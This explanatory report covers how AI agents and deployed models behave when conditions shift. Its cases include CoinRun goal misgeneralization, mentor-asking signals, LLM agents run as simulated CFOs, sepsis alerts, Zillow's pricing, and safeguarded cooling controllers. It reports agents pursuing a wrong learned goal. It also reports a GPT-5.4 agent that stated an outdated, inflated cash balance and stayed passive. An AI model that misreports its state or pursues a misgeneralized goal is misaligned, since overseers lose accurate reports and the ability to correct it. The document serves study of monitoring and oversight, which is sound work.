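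The same pattern appeared in other games. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to open chests with keys when keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. A third agent, trained to reach a yellow line, went to a yellow gem 89% of the time when it had to choose between the gem and a red line. That choice is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered. The designers of the reservoir's reward left a similar gap when they set a penalty for shortfalls before there were any orchards.

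Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later coped with coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without receiving any reward there. But the first two remedies depend on someone knowing that the coin might move, and the third depends on access to the changed levels. The experimenters also chose a change that would separate the coin from the end of the level, so their failure rates do not show how often changes outside the laboratory would expose a wrong goal.

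### Signals for asking for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let the CoinRun agent ask a second agent for help. The second agent had been trained on levels with the coin in random places, and it chose the next move whenever the first agent asked. The researchers tested each method of asking on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent reached the coin when it asked on a given share of steps.

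Five of the methods used the agent's own confidence. Before each move, its network gives every possible action a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The agent asked for help when one of these measures crossed a threshold:

- the highest probability
- the highest logit
- the probability of the action it had picked
- the logit of that action
- the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when they are spread out

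All five methods did better than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent usually asked too late. It ran past the coin without asking, reached the far wall, and began to ask for help when the level did not end.

A likely explanation is that moving the coin hardly changed the agent's overall confidence. The researchers set the thresholds from the training levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile would make the agent ask in the least confident 20% of its training steps. With that threshold, it also asked in about 20% of steps in the changed levels.

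Trinh and colleagues then tried an out-of-distribution detector called Deep SVDD, which learns to map familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere and scores each new observation by its distance from the centre. It barely outperformed the confidence measures when given the raw game image. It did clearly better when given the agent's internal representation of the image, but its requests had no visible connection to the coin.

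An agent that asked for help at random did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the confidence measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests come throughout the level, including before the agent has gone wrong. An agent that asks in a random 10% of steps has a 65% chance of asking at least once in any ten steps. But asking at random would be poor protection against an irreversible error, because if a single step decides the outcome, the agent takes that step without help 90% of the time.

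To find out how much asking for help could improve, the researchers trained two policies on the changed levels to decide which agent should move. An operator could not normally do this, because the new conditions are not available in advance. Both policies far outperformed every other method, including the helper playing alone. The policy that received the raw image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the first agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), because it had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins lay.

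Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably left out the coin. Going right had always been enough during training, so the agent did not need to represent the coin. A confidence measure computed from such a representation cannot detect that the coin has moved. The theorems on asking a mentor would not help either if the agent judged similarity by this representation, because two situations that it represents identically could require different actions.

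### A wider test of asking

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and a robot arm that follows written instructions. In their benchmark, YRC-Bench, an agent that has mastered its training tasks faces harder or different ones alongside an expert it has never worked with. The agent can hand control to the expert and take it back. For each step the expert controls, the benchmark subtracts a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 over 50 steps and α is 0.5, the deduction is 0.1 per step, so leaving the expert in control for the whole task earns 5. The benchmark scores each method over a range of α values.

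Most methods need a threshold, which is hard to set before the agent has worked with the expert. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulated the situation in the old environment, with the trained agent as the expert and a half-trained version of it as the novice, and kept the threshold that worked best. Methods tuned this way did best in 14 of the 19 environments. But the half-trained version has to perform about as badly as the agent will after the change. Tuning therefore requires a rough estimate of that performance, which an operator facing an unforeseen shift would not have. The researchers left out environments where they could not create a suitable half-trained version.

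They compared 23 methods, and none came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a tuned frequency, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Confidence measures significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in the earlier CoinRun study. An engineer therefore has to test a signal for asking on the task at hand rather than choose it by its general reputation.

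Most methods also fell well short of a policy trained on the new conditions with the expert present. Danesh and colleagues looked for the cause by replacing one part of the process at a time. Replacing the rehearsal with a perfect test of each candidate rule made little difference in most environments, but replacing the candidates with rules learned in the new conditions brought large gains in 10 of the 19. The main weakness was therefore the form of the rule, since one threshold on one signal is often too simple. In 15 environments, the policies trained on the new conditions did better with raw observations than with only the agent's internal measures.

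The helpers in both studies were programs that already knew the changed environment and answered immediately, which people often cannot do. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated experts may not capture human variability and bias, and that the burden of asking for help may change over time. The results therefore probably overstate how well these methods would work with human helpers.

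### An agent that keeps learning

An agent can also respond to change by continuing to learn from its own rewards. Shi (2025) tested this in a simulated economy in *Can an AI Agent Hit a Moving Target?*, a working paper from the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO). The agent plays a household that decides every day how much to store and how much money to hold. Money makes purchases cheaper but loses value when prices rise. The money supply stayed constant for about 27 simulated years, then began without warning to grow by 1% a day, which multiplies it almost 38 times in a year.

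After about 60 years in the new regime, an agent that experimented a lot had learned to hold 25% less money, and one that experimented less, 22% less. A household that fully understood each regime would have cut its holdings by around 90%. Shi presents the agents as adaptive, and both moved in the right direction, but even the one that experimented more had made little more than a quarter of the adjustment.

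The agents were slow to adjust partly because holding too much money hardly reduced their reward. The reward was the logarithm of consumption, and the best steady level of consumption was 1.326 in the old regime and 1.322 in the new one. Shi found that the agents have trouble detecting a change when the rewards before and after it are similar, and therefore chose an unrealistically large change. The slow adjustment did little harm in this economy, where the agent that experimented less ended with only 0.6% less wealth than the other. But an agent that learns only from its reward could be just as slow to react to a serious harm that the reward leaves out, such as the loss of the reservoir's orchards.

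### Running a company through a downturn

Language-model agents have general knowledge that the game-playing agents lacked, including that good conditions do not last. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they use this knowledge. Its benchmark, EnterpriseArena, puts an agent in charge of a lending company's finances for 132 simulated months. The company starts with $15 million in cash, and the run ends if its cash falls below zero. Interest rates and other economic conditions follow real data from 2015 to 2025, with the dates disguised so that models cannot recognise the period.

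Each month the agent can consult its staff up to 20 times, for example to check the cash balance or to make a forecast. It then takes one of three actions, which are to close the books to produce accurate accounts, to request new capital, or to pass. A request may fail, and if it succeeds the money takes one to six months to arrive. Companies that survive receive a score based on revenue and remaining cash, minus $5,000 for each consultation.

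Han and colleagues tested eleven models, usually five times each, and two finance professionals, one with more than 8 years of experience and the other with more than 14. The table gives averages.

| Decision maker | Runs that lasted 132 months | Capital raised ($ million) | Highest cash balance ($ million) | Months passed without action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 100% | 207 | 181 | 2% |
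| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 92 | 100 | 58% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50% | 62 | 54 | 83% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 73 | 78 | 82% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 20% | 31 | 56 | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 27 | 52 | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 26 | 52 | 95% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 11 | 45 | 89% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0% | 9 | 44 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 6 | 41 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 2 | 39 | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0 | 39 | 93% |

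Han and colleagues report that 16% of runs survived. That figure seems to exclude Gemini, since the other ten models' rates work out to 8 of 50 runs. Larger models did not reliably do better, and the small Qwen3.5-9B outperformed all the others.

Most failures happened between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions turned from favourable to adverse. The professionals had raised money aggressively in the first 20 months and built a reserve of more than $150 million. The models also had reserves, but these were too small. Han and colleagues write that most of the models stayed near their initial $15 million, but their table shows somewhat higher balances. Even Llama-3.3-70B, which raised nothing, peaked at about $39 million.

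The professionals did not need to predict when the downturn would come, because a large reserve protects a company whenever it comes. A reserve is also unusually cheap in this simulator, since selling shares brings no recurring cost and leftover cash adds to the score. The reservoir's managers, by contrast, can be cautious only by withholding water from farmers. The benchmark therefore shows that most of these models prepared too little, but it does not show whether they could balance preparation against its drawbacks. The link between capital raised and survival is also partly circular, because a company that lasts longer has more time to raise money.

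### Outdated figures and late requests

Records of individual runs show how the models failed. GPT-5.4 began with a thorough review and correctly identified the danger that new loans would use up cash. It then accepted a reassuring forecast and took no action for the rest of the run. In month 57 it described the company's cash as healthy at $10.66 million, when the company actually had $6.3 million. A month later it cited the $6.3 million figure, when only $0.55 million was left.

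The test's design may have contributed to this, because each model's conversation restarted every month and only a notepad carried information over. But GPT-5.4 could have checked the balance at any time for a tiny deduction from its score. The company also kept losing money while the agent did nothing, so passing was not a safe fallback.

Qwen3.5-397B, by contrast, ran repeated forecasts but never closed the books, and it planned for faster growth while its loans were shrinking. It did not request capital until month 33, when the company had $261,000 left and the money could not arrive in time.

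A useful trigger would have to go off much earlier to allow for the time the remedy takes, as with the decision to raise a dam. Between months 54 and 58, GPT-5.4's company lost about $3.3 million a month. At that rate, a six-month wait for new capital would use up about $20 million, and the company had less than $14 million in month 54.

### Later tests with stronger models

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Graphs*, tested other models in the same simulator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived in 44% of runs, Grok 4.1 Fast in 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6%. Han and colleagues had found a 50% survival rate for Gemini, so a few runs with one agent program don't reliably measure a model.

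Lu and colleagues also gave the agents step-by-step advice drawn from a graph of procedures. One piece of advice might be to request capital early if the forecast shows cash falling below a safety margin, which is in effect a trigger. With this advice, survival rose to 58% for Claude, 40% for Grok and 34% for Gemini. Raising money before it was needed was the habit associated with survival in all the models they tested.

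In a further experiment, a language model revised the graph over ten rounds by comparing successful and failed runs. Survival in 20 test runs rose from zero to 85%. But the simulator replays the same economic history every time, so the graph had been fitted to the same downturn used to test it. The result shows that agents can learn a procedure for a known kind of crisis, but not that the procedure would work in a different one.

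*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) tested stronger models on a different company, a software start-up that the agent runs for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. Customers' preferences drift, the economy moves in cycles and competitors improve their products. The agent has to infer these changes from sales records, cancellations and social media posts. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ever finished a run with more than $1 million, and none did so consistently. Every model did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules.

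Claude Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy late into the run and held on to a small customer base. Claude Opus 4.8 tried many things early and won more customers. It became passive once it had built up some cash, and later lost all its customers. The success of the fixed rules supports keeping a simple fallback, though whoever wrote them may have known more about the simulator than the agents did. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, so the results may understate what current agents can do.

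### Changed tools and instructions

In shorter tests, researchers change an agent's tools or instructions and measure how many tasks it still completes. Some of the resulting errors are easy to repair. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* tested agents on changed tool interfaces, where an automatic checker could catch most of the failures. An added repair step recovered failed calls without retraining the model. Calls that left out the tool's name were the main obstacle.

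Agents also struggle when a user's instructions change. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which the user revises or withdraws earlier requests. Over 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the number of outdated requests increased. Eight models were also less likely to solve a task completely when they had to work out the final request from such a conversation than when they received it in a single message. The old requests still influenced the agents' actions.

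On another set of tasks, the average score rose from 0.367 to 0.467 when the agent wrote down the requirements still in force before it acted. The same step might help agents that notice a date has passed but still recommend the old plan.

An agent's own notes can also go out of date. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a stored record of how to use a tool becomes invalid when the tool's interface changes, and that developers rarely version or check such records. An agent that relies on its past successes may then get worse as its memory grows. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the reusable skills that developers give to agents, finds that current systems largely lack any way to detect such changes before they cause failures. It adds that an attacker could exploit this by changing a skill's surroundings rather than the skill itself.

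Tests that score only completed tasks give an agent no credit for stopping or asking for help when it should. EnterpriseArena's agents had no person to ask. Bench2Robust could test stopping because, according to *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), it includes tasks that become impossible partway through. The same paper cites an experiment in which Kraishan introduced faults into agents' tools. The agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit error messages. If a tool starts returning inflows in different units, for example, an agent that asks for help only after an error message will use the wrong numbers.

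## Deployed systems when conditions changed

Unlike experimenters, the operators of a deployed system have to find out for themselves that conditions have changed, and the system keeps acting in the meantime. Records of use can show who noticed a change, how long noticing it took and what people did about it.

### Sepsis alerts early in the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs fast treatment. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. The program repeatedly decides whether to alert staff, though it does not choose treatments. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted its alerts at hospitals in four health systems as COVID-19 arrived.

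| Week, in days after the week of the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported that the model was alerting too often. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

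The reason for the increase is less certain. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious. They write that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a concept shift. They also write that the hospital's clinical AI committee, which one of them chairs, took the model out of use for this reason. But Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct.

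Part of the rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise, to 21%, came from 410 extra alerts a day. Some of these may have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalized in the first wave died or were moved to intensive care. Even a correct alert could have led to the wrong response, because many hospitals had built their procedures around bacterial sepsis.

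A simple chart of the share of patients with alerts might have given an earlier warning. That share averaged 9.0% in the eight weeks before the first case, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. An alarm set three standard deviations above that average would have gone off about two weeks after the first case, when the share reached 10.6%. A similar alarm on the number of alerts would have taken two weeks longer, because the number of patients was falling. This calculation relies on hindsight, and it pools 24 hospitals, whose combined figures vary less than those of any one hospital. The chart also would not have shown whether the alerts had become less accurate.

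Switching off a useful system can also do harm. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced sepsis alerts. This is an association across many different systems, so it does not show how much Michigan's alerts helped patients in April 2020. Neither account of the pause reports how patients fared afterwards.

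### Zillow's home buying

In 2018, Zillow, a US company known for its property websites, started a business called Zillow Offers to buy homes, renovate them and resell them. An algorithm helped set the prices it offered. Feedback was slow because Zillow learned whether it had paid too much for a home only when it came to resell it.

On 18 October 2021, Zillow Group announced that it would sign no more contracts to buy homes that year. According to its annual report, *Form 10-K*, it lacked the capacity to renovate and process the homes it already had. Two weeks later, it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce (Zillow Group, 2021). It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes between July and September for more than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow therefore stopped signing contracts at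 most three and a half months after the first of these purchases.

Zillow's losses continued after it stopped agreeing to new purchases, because it still had to complete the ones it had already agreed to, some of which closed as late as January 2022. It reported write-downs of $407.9 million for all of 2021, and the segment that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax.

In its annual report, the company blamed unpredictable prices, limited capacity and other operational problems, made worse by the pandemic and an unprecedented housing market. Press accounts emphasized the company's own pricing more. Fortune (2022) reported that the algorithm was already struggling to predict prices in the overheated market of spring 2021. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) described a Bank of America analysis of more than 300 homes the company had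 listed for sale.

Investors who sued Zillow, however, allege that it was falling behind its competitors and began a programme called Project Ketchup, in which managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. According to their complaint, as summarised in court orders that Zillow Group (2026) filed with the US Supreme Court, purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. The investors also allege that the programme cut contractors' pay and the work it hired them for, after which many contractors turned jobs down and unsold homes piled up. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives September 2027 as the trial date for these allegations. On appeal, Zillow argued that it had not revealed the manual increases until November 2021, which suggests that it does not deny making them.

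By a rough calculation, increases at the alleged maximum of 7% could account for most of the expected loss, but the complaint does not put the average increase that high. According to the complaint, Zillow overpaid for nearly 18,000 homes and expected to write them down by up to $569 million, or about $32,000 a home. Zillow Offers sold homes for an average of $387,600 in 2021, and 7% of that is about $27,000.

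The size of the algorithm's ordinary errors is a poor measure of the danger. According to the annual report, the public estimate of home values has a median error of 7.26% for homes not on the market. If such errors were independent, overpayments and bargains would largely cancel out over thousands of purchases. But a change in the whole market pushes the errors in the same direction, and even without such a change, owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high.

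Zillow's case is weak evidence of how badly a pricing algorithm performs after conditions change, because the public record does not separate the algorithm's errors from the managers' decisions. It is better evidence of the danger of expanding before results are in. The company sold 15,436 homes in 2021, nearly three times as many as the year before, and it kept buying before it knew what its recent purchases would sell for.

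### Automated cooling with built-in limits

Google's designers expected their cooling controller to make mistakes and built limits around it. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a system that reads thousands of sensors in a data centre every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the system picks the settings with the lowest predicted energy use that meet its safety rules. Several safeguards restrict it:

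- It discards any action in which it has low confidence.
- It checks the chosen action against limits set by the operators, and the data centre's local control system checks it again.
- If the controller breaks a safety rule, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state.
- Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the older hand-written rules then take over smoothly.

The operators' limits were deliberately narrow at first, which gave up some of the possible savings. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. They measured this against the plant's own past performance, so changes in weather or equipment may account for some of it. They do not report how often the automatic switch or an operator had to take over. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics had already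 faulted an earlier Google claim of 40% savings for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The same paper cites savings of 14% to 21% from a different learned controller in a working data centre.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) later made a fairer comparison in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They ran a similar controller for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. They alternated daily between the learned controller and the existing rules, left out the two hours after each handover, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site, and kept conditions within the required limits about as often as the existing rules did.

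The controller used disagreement between several neural networks as its measure of doubt. For each candidate action a, the networks predicted a quantity that had to stay below a limit u, such as a water temperature. The controller kept the action only if

μ(a) + α × σ(a) ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread between the networks and α sets the degree of caution. It usually then chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for doubt. Suppose the limit is 45°F and α is 2. An action with a predicted temperature of 44°F passes if the spread is 0.3°F, but fails if it is 0.8°F.

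This filter works only if the networks disagree when they are wrong. They all learned from the same data, so a sensor that reads a degree too low would mislead them all in the same way. Luo and colleagues found that sensors did drift, and that their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. Chillers also lost capacity over months as dirt and scale built up, then recovered at once after cleaning. The researchers retrained the controller daily on all the data collected so far, and it learned to correct for some of the sensor errors. But they could not test which of their precautions had helped, because conditions kept changing and the trials were short.

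The trials took place between the cold and hot seasons and included no sudden emergency, so they are better evidence about gradual change than about sudden change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts them as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Their design could still be used to monitor a controller in use. An operator who ran the old rules one day in ten would always have a fresh comparison under current conditions, but would lose about a tenth of the savings.

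### A simple controller in reserve

The hand-written rules behind Google's controller follow an older idea in engineering, now called runtime assurance. The computer scientist Lui Sha set it out in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His design pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify:

1. The engineers find a set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe.
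2. The complex controller runs the system as long as the state remains inside that set.
3. A monitor hands control to the simple controller before the complex one can take the system out of the set.

For many physical systems, engineers can describe the safe set with a function V of the state x that never increases while the simple controller is running. The set is every x for which V(x) ≤ c, with c small enough to exclude any dangerous state. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the complex controller, which makes the design attractive for neural networks. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controls used the proven control laws of the older 747.

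The proof depends on a model of the physical system, and a change in conditions can make that model wrong. Suppose a server room must stay below 27°C and warms by at most 0.1°C a minute when cooling is inadequate. The monitor checks every five minutes, and the backup needs ten minutes to take effect. The room can therefore warm by 1.5°C before the backup works, so the monitor has to switch at 25.5°C. If the owner later installs servers that warm the room by 0.3°C a minute, switching at 25.5°C lets the room reach 30°C. A chiller clogged with scale would also let the room get too hot, because the backup would take longer to work. Engineers need to recheck the switching point whenever the equipment changes, even if they have not changed the learned policy.

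The design also needs a safe action to switch to. A cooling plant can return to its old rules, and a hospital can return to the checks its staff made before it had the software. A company that owns thousands of unsold homes has no such safe action, because it loses money if prices fall while it does nothing.

The simple controller can also take over from a person. Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot does not react in time, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. It does not have to detect why the pilot failed to act, because the same manoeuvre works whatever the reason.

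### Handing control to people

People who take over from a machine have a harder job because they first have to work out what is wrong. The crash of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009 is among the best-documented examples. The aircraft's autopilot followed rules that engineers had written, not a learned policy, but it detected that its inputs were unreliable and handed control to the pilots, as designers often want a learned controller to do.

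The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its 2012 final report. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed while the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The autopilot disconnected when the speed readings became inconsistent. One of the two co-pilots took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

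Detection was fast, and reliable speed readings returned within about a minute. The crew did not apply the existing procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was to hold a set pitch and engine power. The co-pilots had not trained for unreliable airspeed or for flying by hand at high altitude. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, yet the crew never recognised the stall. When the measured speed became very low, the computers rejected the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but it could then restart the warning.

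An autopilot that held pitch and power steady for that first minute might have given the crew time to understand the problem. The case therefore supports combining deferral with a fallback. It also suggests that a controller should tell people that it has stopped, what it no longer relies on, and what state it is leaving them in.

Handing over to staff too often causes a different problem. Many alerts are false even in ordinary conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found six false alerts for every true one at the threshold its researchers chose, and the model still caught only 62% of sepsis cases. If a shift then adds 43% more alerts, staff have less time to judge each one, a danger that models of limited attention describe.

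Gamble and Gao explain that an earlier version of Google's cooling system only made recommendations, which operators checked and carried out. The operators found that this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the energy savings without it. A system that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so people can set limits on its decisions but can't give each one much thought.

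Relying on a system can also weaken the skills people need when they take over from it. Finlayson and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists became worse at detecting disease in mammograms when they relied too much on a computer aid.

### When people misread the new conditions

A person who takes over also learned from the past, and may misjudge the new conditions as badly as the controller does. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem with a method engineers use to find hazards in aircraft and other dangerous systems. It treats the human supervisor as a controller too, with a mental model of how the AI system behaves. In one of its scenarios, the environment shifts and the AI system starts to perform poorly, but the monitoring does not detect this. The supervisor still expects the old behaviour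 and follows safety procedures that no longer fit.

Barrett and colleagues also describe how supervision weakens while everything seems to go well. A long period without accidents may be luck, but managers can take it as proof that the precautions were unnecessary. An organisation may come to depend on a system so heavily that its managers are unwilling to switch it off, even when they see the need. The researchers list ways control can fail but do not measure how common they are. Their worked example, an AI system that monitors chats for an intelligence agency, is hypothetical.

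People at Zillow misread the housing market in both 2020 and 2021. Fortune reports that in 2020 the company prepared for a stagnant market and halved what it charged estate agents for leads, shortly before a historic boom. In November 2021, after its algorithm's prices had proved too high, the company forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the last quarter. This was too pessimistic, as its write-downs for the whole year were only about $104 million more than it had reported for the third quarter. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that homes were selling faster and at better prices than the company had projected (RISMedia, 2022).

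The nurses in Michigan did better, probably because they had information that the model lacked. They could see that their patients had a new disease, which no data from before the pandemic included. The pilots of Flight 447 had far more general knowledge than their autopilot, but they had to rely on partly unreliable instruments to judge the situation. Experience of the old conditions is therefore a poor reason to defer to someone. A better reason is that the person can observe something relevant that the controller cannot, and has time to use it.

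Finlayson and colleagues divide the work of noticing a shift between a hospital committee and clinical staff. The committee watches for changes in equipment, software and patient groups, and monitors the model's accuracy. Doctors and nurses report what the committee's figures may miss, such as a new form that changes how staff record a symptom, or predictions that clash with their own judgement. The committee has to make reporting easy and tell staff what it did with each report, or they may stop reporting problems.

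Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits to find weaknesses before an accident, and a formal safety check whenever someone changes the system. These measures help with changes an organisation makes itself. During the cooling trials, for example, engineers made several changes to the software that carried out the controller's commands. An audit is less likely to reveal a change in the outside world unless the auditors compare recent outcomes with what the supervisors expected.

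### Rules on monitoring and updates

In 2021, Finlayson and colleagues called the oversight of medical AI inconsistent and undeveloped. Since then, lawmakers have begun to deal with the problem that a system goes out of date if it never changes, but each update can introduce new errors that earlier tests did not cover.

US law has allowed a compromise for medical devices since the end of 2022. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. This suits a model that needs retraining on data from newer patients. It helps less after a surprise like COVID-19, because the necessary change may not be in the plan.

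The European Union's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk. It requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and users such as hospitals to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A system must be assessed again after a substantial modification, but not after changes to a learning system that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment.

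Neither law sets how far performance may fall before someone has to act, so the operator still has to choose between more false alarms and more missed changes. Retraining also needs to be tested. Luo and colleagues found that their model could predict energy use accurately while ignoring the controller's actions, because the old rules had rarely varied those actions. An accuracy score did not reveal this fault, so they wrote tests based on engineers' knowledge, such as whether predicted energy use changed as expected when the chilled water became half a degree warmer. Finlayson and colleagues also suggest running a model silently at first in a new setting and comparing its output with events before anyone acts on it.
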